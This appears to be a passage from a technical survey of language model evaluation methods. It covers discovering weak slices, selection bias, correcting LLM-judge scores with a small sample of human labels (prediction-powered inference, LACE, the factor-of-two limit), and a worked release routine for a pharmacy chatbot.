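Later work has done little to repeat this test. *HiBug2* (2025) reports a study in which four practitioners compared the new tool with its predecessor on images of bears. All four preferred the new tool on every criterion, including coherence and overall experience, but the study did not check whether their beliefs about the model were true. In Johnson and colleagues' study, people also found PlaneSpot's groups easy to describe.

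For language models, the closest study is Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. Stringham and colleagues investigated why an earlier attempt to teach people where GPT-3.5 fails had not made them more accurate when they answered exam questions with its help. They first checked that there were failure patterns to teach, grouping questions under existing labels such as the school standard that a mathematics problem tests. On one set of 4,900 problems, GPT-3.5 got at least a third of the answers wrong in five of these groups, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one such group, with 11.2% of its errors.

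They then tested whether automatic methods could recover these known patterns. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common came fairly close in some cases, but the clustering method from the earlier attempt did not.

Finally, they taught people failure patterns. People became better at predicting when the model would fail, but their accuracy when working with it did not improve. This makes sense, because someone may correctly distrust the model's answer to an algebra problem and still be unable to solve it. The study shows that people can use a description of a weakness. Johnson and colleagues asked whether people can work out a correct description from an algorithm's output, and this remains largely untested for language models.

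### Slices by skill

Questions in language model benchmarks can also be grouped by the skills needed to answer them. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each of about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, most of them with images. After each step, GPT-4o listed the skill involved under several names, from general to specific, such as "visual recognition" and "treble clef recognition". Questions that share a skill form a slice, even if they come from different benchmarks. This gave 278 slices of at least 100 questions, or 332 after the researchers merged skills with nearly identical names.

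Three models checked a sample of GPT-4o's skill labels, mixed with random wrong ones, and judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels relevant. People who checked 640 skills judged 95.7% of its labels relevant. The labels were about as good on questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. This matters because those questions often distinguish strong models.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4 points of one another, but they differed a great deal on individual skills. Gemini was 18 points better than the other two on average at computing molar mass and 19 points worse at applying constitutional law. A law firm and a chemistry department would have had no reason to choose different models if they had compared only overall accuracy.

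These gaps are the most extreme of several hundred, so luck probably explains some of their size. On a slice of 100 questions with accuracy near 50%, the difference between one model and the average of two others has a standard error of about 6 points if their results are independent. The largest of 300 such differences would then be nearly 18 points even if all three models were equally good on every slice. The real noise is smaller, because models tend to fail on the same questions and many slices overlap or are larger. Still, the advantage in molar mass will probably be less than 18 points on new questions.

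Other evidence in the study makes it likely that much of the pattern is real. Gemini's worst skills were nearly all legal ones. The researchers also sent each question to whichever model had done best on the relevant skills, leaving that question out when they calculated the skill scores. This raised accuracy by about 3 points compared with using any single model for every question. A model's skill scores on the text-only MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.79 or more with its scores for the same skills on the benchmarks with images.

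*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges skills in a tree, so nobody has to choose in advance how specific they should be. A language model describes the ability each question needs, and a program repeatedly splits the questions into clusters with similar descriptions. At each branch, a statistical test checks whether the evaluated model's accuracy is below a chosen threshold. The program reports a branch only if its larger sub-branches are weak too, so it won't report "algebra" if the evaluated model is bad only at abstract algebra. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% at counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% at using trigonometry to analyse geometric figures.

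EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of tests it runs, but Zeng and colleagues checked the weak branches on separate questions, where accuracy was also generally below the threshold. Training a model on extra problems aimed at its weak branches raised its MATH score 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics problems did.

Their most instructive result came from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a branch about ethical and sensitive communication. The researchers read the prompts and found many toxic requests, for which voters had tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The pattern in the votes was real, but somebody had to read the cases to see that it reflected voters' preferences rather than a weakness in GPT-4.

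### Sorting failures by cause

Two models can fail the same question for different reasons, such as a wrong formula or a missing part of the answer. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by cause. In its method, ErrorMap, an "analyst" language model reads each wrong answer alongside the reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, finds the first major mistake and gives it a short label. The analyst then groups the labels into categories over several rounds and assigns every failure to a category.

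ErrorAtlas is the set of 17 categories that came out when the researchers applied this to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. These were the most common:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Leaving out something the task required | 15.6% |
| Misunderstanding the task | 11.5% |
| Faulty logic | 9.1% |
| Misidentifying a thing or concept | 9.0% |
| Wrong calculation | 8.5% |
| Wrong output format | 7.7% |

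Ashury-Tahan and colleagues point out that researchers have written far less about omissions than about reasoning errors or hallucinations. They also estimate that about 44% of the errors on three demanding benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, have little to do with reasoning. The figure depends on how such errors are defined. It includes calculation errors, which make up 22% of the failures on these benchmarks, and many people would say that a mathematics test should measure calculation.

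ErrorMap's validation is fairly weak. Another language model saw each failure with its assigned category and a randomly chosen wrong one, and picked the assigned category 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a random alternative is often easy to rule out. More encouragingly, ErrorMap's categories had roughly the same shares of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro as in an earlier classification by hand, although the shares could match even if many individual diagnoses were wrong.

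One of the paper's own examples shows the difficulty. A model answered that nine planes divide space into 166 regions, when the right answer was 48. The analyst attributed the error to the model using the formula for planes in general position, which assumes, among other things, that no two are parallel. But that formula gives 130 for nine planes, so the model must have made some other mistake as well or instead.

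A cause is also different from a slice. The 15.6% is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often models leave something out. To measure that, a developer could collect requests with several parts and count how many answers are incomplete. ErrorAtlas can help the developer choose which requests to collect.

### Why a discovered slice looks worse than it is

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives a bad answer in 10% of conversations, whatever the subject. A program sorts 1,000 conversations into 50 groups of 20 and reports the group with the most bad answers. The average group has two, but there is an 89% chance that the reported group has five or more, which would look like a weakness with a failure rate of at least 25%. If pharmacists then labelled 200 new conversations like those in that group, they would find about 20 bad answers, or 10%.

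The program picked the group because of its bad luck in this sample, and that luck doesn't carry over to new conversations. Methods such as Domino can exaggerate a group's failure rate even more, because they also use the errors to set the group's boundaries. Selection inflates the measured failure rates of real weaknesses too. A group that truly fails 20% of the time is more likely to top the list in a sample where it happens to fail 30% of the time.

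Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show the effect in results from Claude Haiku 4.5. They split a set of questions about documents, searched one part for properties linked to errors, and kept another part to check the findings. One property, a high density of names and similar phrases, was associated with an error rate 36 points lower in the first part. In the second part, the difference was 5 points.

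Another test used questions that required the model to look up a code in linked tables, some through a longer chain of lookups. The search found six patterns, five of them related to the long chains, and all six held up in the second part. The three largest gaps shrank, from 67 to 48 points, from 55 to 42 and from 44 to 34, while the three smallest grew. One would expect this if luck had helped to put the largest gaps at the top.

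JANUS screens candidate patterns by comparing them with decoys, which are copies of the same properties, shuffled at random across the questions. A pattern that passes must then show a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction in the second part of the data, which contains separate cases. A standard correction for multiple tests, followed by the same second check, found the same six patterns as JANUS and produced fewer false alarms in simulations. The check on separate cases matters more than the choice of screening method.

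With small samples, that check misses many real weaknesses. With about 80 questions in each part, JANUS confirmed a real 10-point gap in only 3.3% of simulations, and the gap had to be about 36 or 37 points for it to succeed 80% of the time. Splitting a small test set in half therefore avoids many false alarms but misses most moderate weaknesses.

### Confirming a slice with new labels

A better plan is to search the whole existing set and check the findings on newly collected cases. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) similarly treats automatic discovery as a way to generate hypotheses and complete slices as the way to validate them. A complete slice contains all the cases that fit a description, including those the model handled well. In the giraffe example, it would contain all 200 photographs with fences, and the supposed weakness would disappear.

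Suppose the pharmacy's program returns 20 conversations with six bad answers, most of them about medicines for people who are also taking something else. Someone reads the conversations and writes an inclusion rule. Ideally a colleague does the same independently, since people often see different things in the same group. The team then draws 200 new conversations that fit the rule, and pharmacists label them as usual. If 20 answers are bad, the true rate is probably between 7% and 15%, and the chatbot is no worse on these questions than elsewhere. If 50 are bad, the team has found a serious weakness and a usable estimate of its size.

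The labels should come from people even if the search used automatic scores. Grading mistakes can cluster just as a model's mistakes do, and a search for low-scoring groups will find both kinds of mistake. Running the same grader on new cases would repeat its mistakes and seem to confirm the weakness.

The pharmacy can collect two hundred labels for one or two candidates, but not for the dozens that a program can propose. It should start with the candidates that could hurt someone, even if others have higher measured failure rates. It still needs its random sample of all conversations. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs can give "a false sense of security", and advise also testing on representative, accurately labelled data.

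## Combining automatic scores with a few human labels

Representative, accurately labelled data are expensive. Pharmacists might have time to label only 200 of a chatbot's answers, while a model judge can score all 10,000 from the past month but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses the 200 human labels to estimate how far off the judge is on average, and then corrects the judge's average score across all 10,000.

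### Correcting the judge's score

Suppose the judge passes 84% of the 10,000 answers. The pharmacists label a random 200 of them and pass 73%, while the judge passes 85% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on these answers is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 84 − 12, or 72%.

In symbols, J is the judge's verdict on an answer and H is the human one, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With N answers in total, of which n have human labels,

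estimate = (average of J over all N) + (average of H − J over the n labelled)

The first term contains the judge's average error, and the second estimates the same error with the opposite sign. If the labelled answers are a random sample, the errors cancel on average, however inaccurate the judge is.

The judge's own 84% has a sampling margin of only 0.7 points, so it looks far more precise than the pharmacists' 73%, which has a margin of 6.2. It is also about 12 points too high, and having the same judge score more answers would not help. The labelled answers show where the error comes from:

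| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists: pass | 143 | 3 | 146 |
| Pharmacists: fail | 27 | 27 | 54 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The judge passes half of the bad answers and hardly ever fails a good one.

The 12 points can't be measured once and subtracted from every later score, because the gap changes with the quality of the chatbot's answers. If a new version gave good answers 85% of the time instead of 73%, a judge with the same error rates would raise its score only from 85% to about 91%, because there would be fewer bad answers for it to pass. Subtracting 12 points would then give 79%, which misses about half of the improvement.

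Another approach is to assume that the judge's two error rates stay the same. If it passes 98% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, an overall pass rate of 84% implies that (84 − 50) / (98 − 50), or 71%, of the answers are good. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of cases. The rates can still change when a new model makes mistakes that the judge misses more often, so each release needs some new labels.

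### How much the judge helps

The same estimate can also start from the human labels:

estimate = (average H, labelled) − λ × (average J, labelled − average J, all)

The judge passed 85% of the labelled answers but 84% of all answers. The 200 were therefore probably slightly better than usual, and the pharmacists' 73% is probably a little high. The tuning coefficient λ sets how much of that one-point difference to subtract. With λ = 1 the result is 72%, as before, and with λ = 0 the judge has no influence. The best value is

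λ = covariance of H and J / variance of J

which is about 0.7 here and gives 72.3%. If the judge's verdicts have nothing to do with the pharmacists', λ is close to zero and the estimate falls back on the human labels.

When there are many more automatic scores than labels, the variance of the tuned estimate is approximately

(variance of H / n) × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example ρ is 0.6, so the variance falls by 36%. The margin shrinks from 6.2 points to about 4.9, as if the pharmacists had labelled 200 / 0.64, or about 312, answers. Other correlations would give these results:

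| Correlation | 95% margin with 200 labels | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 points | 200 |
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 4.9 | 312 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1,053 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that for pass/fail scores, no other unbiased method can do better with the same data unless it models how the scores depend on the individual question. A hundred times as many judge scores would hardly change the table, because the human labels limit the precision.

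A judge's rate of agreement with human labels is a poor guide to how many labels it can save. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random, the judge agrees with the human labels on 82% of answers. But its verdicts have zero correlation with those labels, so using it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

### Different errors in different slices

Now suppose the 10,000 answers consist of 9,000 ordinary ones and 1,000 about medicines, and the pharmacists label 100 of each:

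| | Ordinary | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, all answers | 85% | 75% |
| Judge passes, labelled answers | 86% | 76% |
| Pharmacists pass, labelled answers | 76% | 46% |
| Tuned estimate | 75% | 46% |
| Correlation | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Margin, human labels only | 8.4 points | 9.8 points |
| Margin, tuned estimate | 6.4 | 9.5 |

These figures combine to give the same overall results for the chatbot and judge as before. The judge overestimates the score by 10 points on ordinary answers and by 30 points on answers about medicines. Applying the overall correction of 12 points to the medicines slice would give 63% instead of 46%.

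The judge is also nearly useless for measuring that slice. With λ fixed at 1, using it would widen the margin from 9.8 points to about 11. A team should therefore calculate λ separately for each slice, and should not assume that a judge with a good overall correlation will reduce the number of human labels needed where those labels matter most.

Stratified prediction-powered inference corrects each group separately, then averages the results, weighting each group by its share of all answers. Here that gives 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 46, or 72%. The overall margin is 5.8 points, compared with 4.9 for 200 labels drawn at random, because half of the labels went to a tenth of the answers. In return, the medicines slice has 100 labels, whereas a random 200 would have included about 20 answers on medicines, with a margin of about 22 points for that slice.

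Spreading a few labels over too many groups can increase the error. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, compared random labelling with spreading the labels in proportion over 10 or 25 groups. With 50 or 100 labels, grouping gave a typical squared error 1.2 to 1.7 times that of random labelling. Grouping gave a smaller error than random labelling only with 200 labels.

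Another way to deal with small slices is to pool them, which means moving each slice's estimate some way towards the overall average:

pooled estimate = B × (slice estimate) + (1 − B) × (overall estimate)

B = T² / (T² + E²)

Here T is how much true pass rates typically vary between slices, and E is the standard error of the slice's own estimate. Suppose 9 of 20 labelled answers in a slice pass (45%), the overall pass rate is 72%, and T is 10 points. Then E is about 11 points, B is 0.45, and the pooled estimate is 60%. With 200 labels and the same slice pass rate, the pooled estimate would be 48%.

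Pooling reduces the average error over many slices, since most extreme results in small samples are partly luck. It therefore works well for a table of 50 subjects but badly for the one slice a team is worried about. If that slice's true pass rate is 45%, pooling makes it look 15 points better because the system does well on other kinds of answer. A slice that can block a release should have enough labels of its own to be estimated without pooling.

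### Comparing two versions

Most evaluations test whether a new version is better than the old one, and the same correction works for the difference between them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies it to machine translation, where people rate translations and researchers have built dozens of automatic metrics.

The two versions should answer the same questions. Suppose that on 200 labelled questions the new chatbot fixes 14 of the old one's failures and adds 6 new ones, which raises the pass rate from 73% to 77%. With human labels alone, the margin of error on this 4-point gain is 4.3 points, compared with about 8.5 if each version had answered a separate set of 200 questions. If the judge's score differences between the two versions correlate with the pharmacists' at 0.5, combining the judge's scores with the human labels reduces the margin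 to about 3.8 points. In Gao and colleagues' translation data, giving the two systems different texts raised the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

They also propose a way to choose between automatic metrics, the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio:

saving ratio = average, over all pairs of systems, of (correlation between human and automatic score differences)²

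The squared correlation between the metric and the human labels is approximately the share of labels that the metric can save without widening the margin of error. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36%, so 128 labels with the metric would give the same margin as 200 without it. Because the correlation is squared, a metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher can be as useful as one that scores the better translation higher, as long as λ is negative.

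Gao and colleagues tested the approach on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They repeatedly drew between 20 and 200 texts with human ratings and 800 with only automatic scores. With GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model, 95% intervals from automatic scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined both sources contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. The neural metric MetricX narrowed the combined intervals much more than BLEU did, an older metric that counts overlapping phrases.

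The saving ratio also separated good metrics from bad ones more clearly than the usual measures of agreement. On the Japanese–English data, 500 of the 595 pairs of metrics differed significantly on this ratio, compared with 389 on the next best measure. A team with 200 labelled answers could use the same squared correlation to choose a judge. The ratio does not show whether a judge is safe to use without human labels.

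With few labels, the usual significance test for the combined estimate can produce too many false positives, partly because it estimates the variances and λ from the same small sample. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large an average would arise by chance. This test was more reliable in their simulations, but it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically around their average.

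### Choosing which answers to label

Labels can do more good where the judge is likely to be wrong. In the method that Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, describe, each answer x gets a human label with some probability p(x). An unlabelled answer contributes J to the average, and a labelled one contributes

J + (H − J) / p(x)

A labelled answer that had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen counts ten times, which keeps the estimate unbiased even though some answers were more likely to be chosen than others.

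The best p(x) is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on such answers. Above a threshold, every answer gets a label. In the pharmacy example, the judge disagrees with the pharmacists on 12% of ordinary answers and 42% of those about medicines, so answers about medicines should get labels at √(42 / 12) ≈ 1.9 times the rate of ordinary ones. If the judge is equally reliable on all answers, uniform random sampling is best.

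A team needs some human labels before it can know where the judge goes wrong, and judges can be wrong where they seem reliable. If an answer has a 1% chance of being labelled and the judge is wrong about it, that correction counts a hundred times. Setting a minimum labelling probability of, say, a quarter of the average rate would limit how much any one correction can count.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also work out what share of answers to label when the prices of the judge and the human are known. For random labelling it is

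p = √[(judge's price / human price) × D / (variance of H − D)]

where D is the average squared difference between H and J. If D is nearly as large as the variance of H, or larger, the judge isn't worth its price and people should label everything.

Suppose a judge costs 4 cents per answer and a pharmacist costs $4. Scoring 10,000 answers and labelling 200 then costs $1,200. Spending the same money on 300 pharmacist labels and no judge would give a margin of about 5.0 points instead of 4.9. According to the formula, the best split is to score about 1,600 answers and label about 280 of them (18%), for a margin of 4.6. Beyond a certain point, more automatic scores do little to improve the overall estimate, though a team may have other uses for them, such as searching for weak slices.

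When several judges are available at different prices, human labels on a few hundred answers can be used to correct a strong judge's scores, and the strong judge's scores on a few thousand answers can be used to correct a cheap judge's. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answers each combination of judges should score within a budget. The method had lower error than existing ones in three kinds of language model evaluation. It relied on cheap judges when the budget was small and added better ones as the budget grew. It needs an initial labelled sample, or an older dataset, to estimate how closely the judges' scores are related.

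### The factor-of-two limit

The main theorem in Dorner and colleagues' paper, subtitled "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", applies to pass/fail scores and a random sample of human labels. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, then ρ² is at most 0.5. An unbiased method can then at most double the effective number of labels, however many answers the judge scores.

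For example, a model might be right 90% of the time, with a judge that agrees with people on 90% of its answers. At best, in every 100 answers, the judge catches all 10 failures but also marks 10 good answers as failures. Half of the answers it marks as failures are then good, ρ² is 0.44, and 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate as precise as 360 labels alone. The judge would help less if any of its 10 mistakes were missed failures instead. Because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, real failures are hard to tell from the judge's errors.

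The pharmacy's judge agrees with the pharmacists on 85% of answers, and the chatbot is right on only about 72%, so the theorem doesn't apply here. Even so, the gain was only 1.56. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, the theorem would apply only if the chatbot were right more than about 96% of the time.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible gains on real data. On MMLU, gains exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, gains never exceeded two. Gains were larger when Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of verdicts, and slightly above two when it judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. They note that earlier studies of such methods rarely found gains above 50%.

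Without any human labels, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more, so their true scores are 85 and 90. If the models are graded against the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores 90, because a model is marked wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong.

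The most promising way around the limit is to make judging easier than answering. If the pharmacy gives its judge the maximum dose from the product label, the judge only has to compare two numbers, while the chatbot has to respond to a worried parent. In the more general version of the theorem, if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the gain can be up to 2/ε. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could therefore, in principle, make the human labels worth eight times as many.

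### LACE and its larger gains

Zhang and colleagues report gains well above two with a method they call LACE (Local Augmented Control-Variate Evaluation). It estimates a model's score in each slice from several cheap signals instead of one verdict. In their tests there were six: a judge's average score over three wordings of its instructions, the amount by which those three scores varied, the model's own stated confidence, and comparisons of its answer with those of three other models. Within a slice,

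estimate = (average H, labelled) − β · (average signals, labelled − average signals, all)

This has the same form as the earlier formula, with a list of coefficients β in place of λ. LACE centres the signals, using only their differences from the slice's average. A judge whose scores on medicines are 30 points too high raises both averages in the brackets by 30, so its bias cancels. LACE learns β from the labels in or near the slice, so a signal can have a large weight in one slice and none in another. A penalty pulls β towards zero to keep it stable when labels are few.

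If π is the share of the slice's cases that have labels, and R² is the share of the variation in human labels that the signals explain within the slice, then in large samples

gain = 1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²)

With a tenth of the cases labelled and an R² of 0.5, the gain is 1.8, so the method needs a little over half as many labels for the same precision. Even signals that predict the labels perfectly can't raise the gain above 1/π, where π is the share of cases labelled.

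Zhang and colleagues tested LACE with three models on eight benchmarks, using 500 items from each and revealing the correct results for 50, 100 or 200 of them. LACE's squared error was on average 5.5 times smaller than that of the labels alone, with a range of 2.73 to 11.03. It beat every other method in all 72 combinations of model, benchmark and number of labels.

These results don't contradict the factor-of-two theorem, because the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was much stronger than the models it judged (Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B). Opus also wrote one of the three answers used for comparison, and comparing an answer with one from a much stronger model is probably close to checking it against an answer key. Without these comparisons, LACE kept only 42% to 52% of its efficiency. With the judge's average score as the only signal, the average gain was 1.05.

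The test in which Llama 3.1 8B replaced Opus as both judge and comparison model is a harder case for the theorem. The average gain was still 3.8, although Qwen3 32B is much larger than this judge. But that average covers all three models, and the paper doesn't compare the judge's accuracy with each model's, so the result doesn't show whether the theorem's condition ever held. This is worth testing directly with a judge known to be weaker than the model.

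Also, the headline gains measure how close LACE comes to the result of labelling all 500 items in a fixed set, whereas a company usually wants to know how its chatbot will do on new questions. With 200 of the 500 items labelled, the formula for new questions limits the gain to 2.5, but all 24 reported gains at 200 labels are higher. In simulations where the target was the whole population of cases, the average gain was 2.1.

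For slices like children's doses, the gains may be smaller still. The main results also use labels from neighbouring cases, such as problems one level harder. When Zhang and colleagues treated each level or school grade as a separate slice, the gains ranged from 0.34 to 7.27. In 8 of the 27 combinations, LACE did worse than the labels alone, always with 50 or 100 labels. This is expected, because 50 labels spread over 11 school grades leave four or five per grade to estimate six coefficients.

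LACE is therefore worth trying when a strong judge evaluates a cheaper model and each slice has dozens of labels. For a new model that is about as good as any available judge, a team should expect the judge's scores to at most double the value of its labels, and probably to add less than that.

### What the mathematics assumes

All these methods assume that the team picks answers for human labelling at random, with known probabilities. If the pharmacists instead label 200 answers that drew complaints, they might pass 40% while the judge passes 70%. Subtracting the 30-point difference from 84% would give 54%, with a margin of error that looked as trustworthy as before. That estimate would be wrong because the judge's error on answers that drew complaints differs from its error on the rest.

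The labels also have to be right, because the correction moves the judge's score towards the labellers' verdicts. If the pharmacists wrongly pass one bad answer in ten, an estimate of 72% corresponds to a true rate of about 69%, and more labels from the same pharmacists won't reveal the gap. Gao and colleagues' margins also don't account for disagreement between labellers. Written labelling rules and a second labeller help with these problems more than any formula does.

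Finally, the 10,000 answers have to resemble the ones the estimate is meant to cover. Prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge's errors but not for an unrepresentative set of questions, so a precise estimate from last winter's questions can be a poor forecast for hay fever season. Weighting the slices by their shares of current use helps if the mix of questions has changed. LACE has a version that does this, which Zhang and colleagues have analysed mathematically but not tested on real data.

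### A routine for each release

The pharmacy could combine these methods as follows. It draws 2,000 questions at random from real use and freezes them, along with the settings, the judge and the judge's instructions. Every new version of the chatbot answers all 2,000, and the team tracks the judge's average as the aggregate score. If the team replaces the judge, the new one also has to score the old version's answers.

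The pharmacists label the new version's answers to 200 of the 2,000 questions, chosen at random, and the team compares these labels with those for the old version's answers to the same questions. It publishes the judge's score next to the corrected score, which has a margin of error of about 5 points. A growing gap between the two scores may mean that the chatbot is being optimized for the judge's score rather than for better answers. The team should periodically draw new questions so that nobody tunes the chatbot to the old ones.

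The team also keeps a few slices for failures that could hurt someone. Each has 200 labelled cases and a pass threshold that the team sets before seeing any results. For children's doses, it might require the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval to be below 5%, which allows at most three failures in 200. A version with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 1% of the time, and one with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 86% of the time.

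With three such slices, a version that fails 1% of the time in each would miss at least one threshold 37% of the time. Labelling 400 cases per slice and allowing up to 11 failures in each would nearly eliminate these false alarms.

The slices and the aggregate will sometimes disagree, so the team needs a rule for that too:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The corrected score holds up and every slice passes | Release |
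| The corrected score rises but a slice fails | Hold the release, or send that kind of question to a pharmacist until a fix passes on new cases |
| The judge's score rises but the corrected score doesn't | Go by the human labels, and read the answers on which the judge and the pharmacists differ |
| The corrected score falls by more than the margin for the difference, but every slice passes | Hold the release and find out which other answers got worse |
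| Everything passes but testers are uneasy | Label a small slice of what worries them before deciding |

A failed slice outweighs a better aggregate because failures on a rare kind of question hardly affect the average, even when they are dangerous. The team should write this rule down before the results arrive, when nobody knows which release it would delay.
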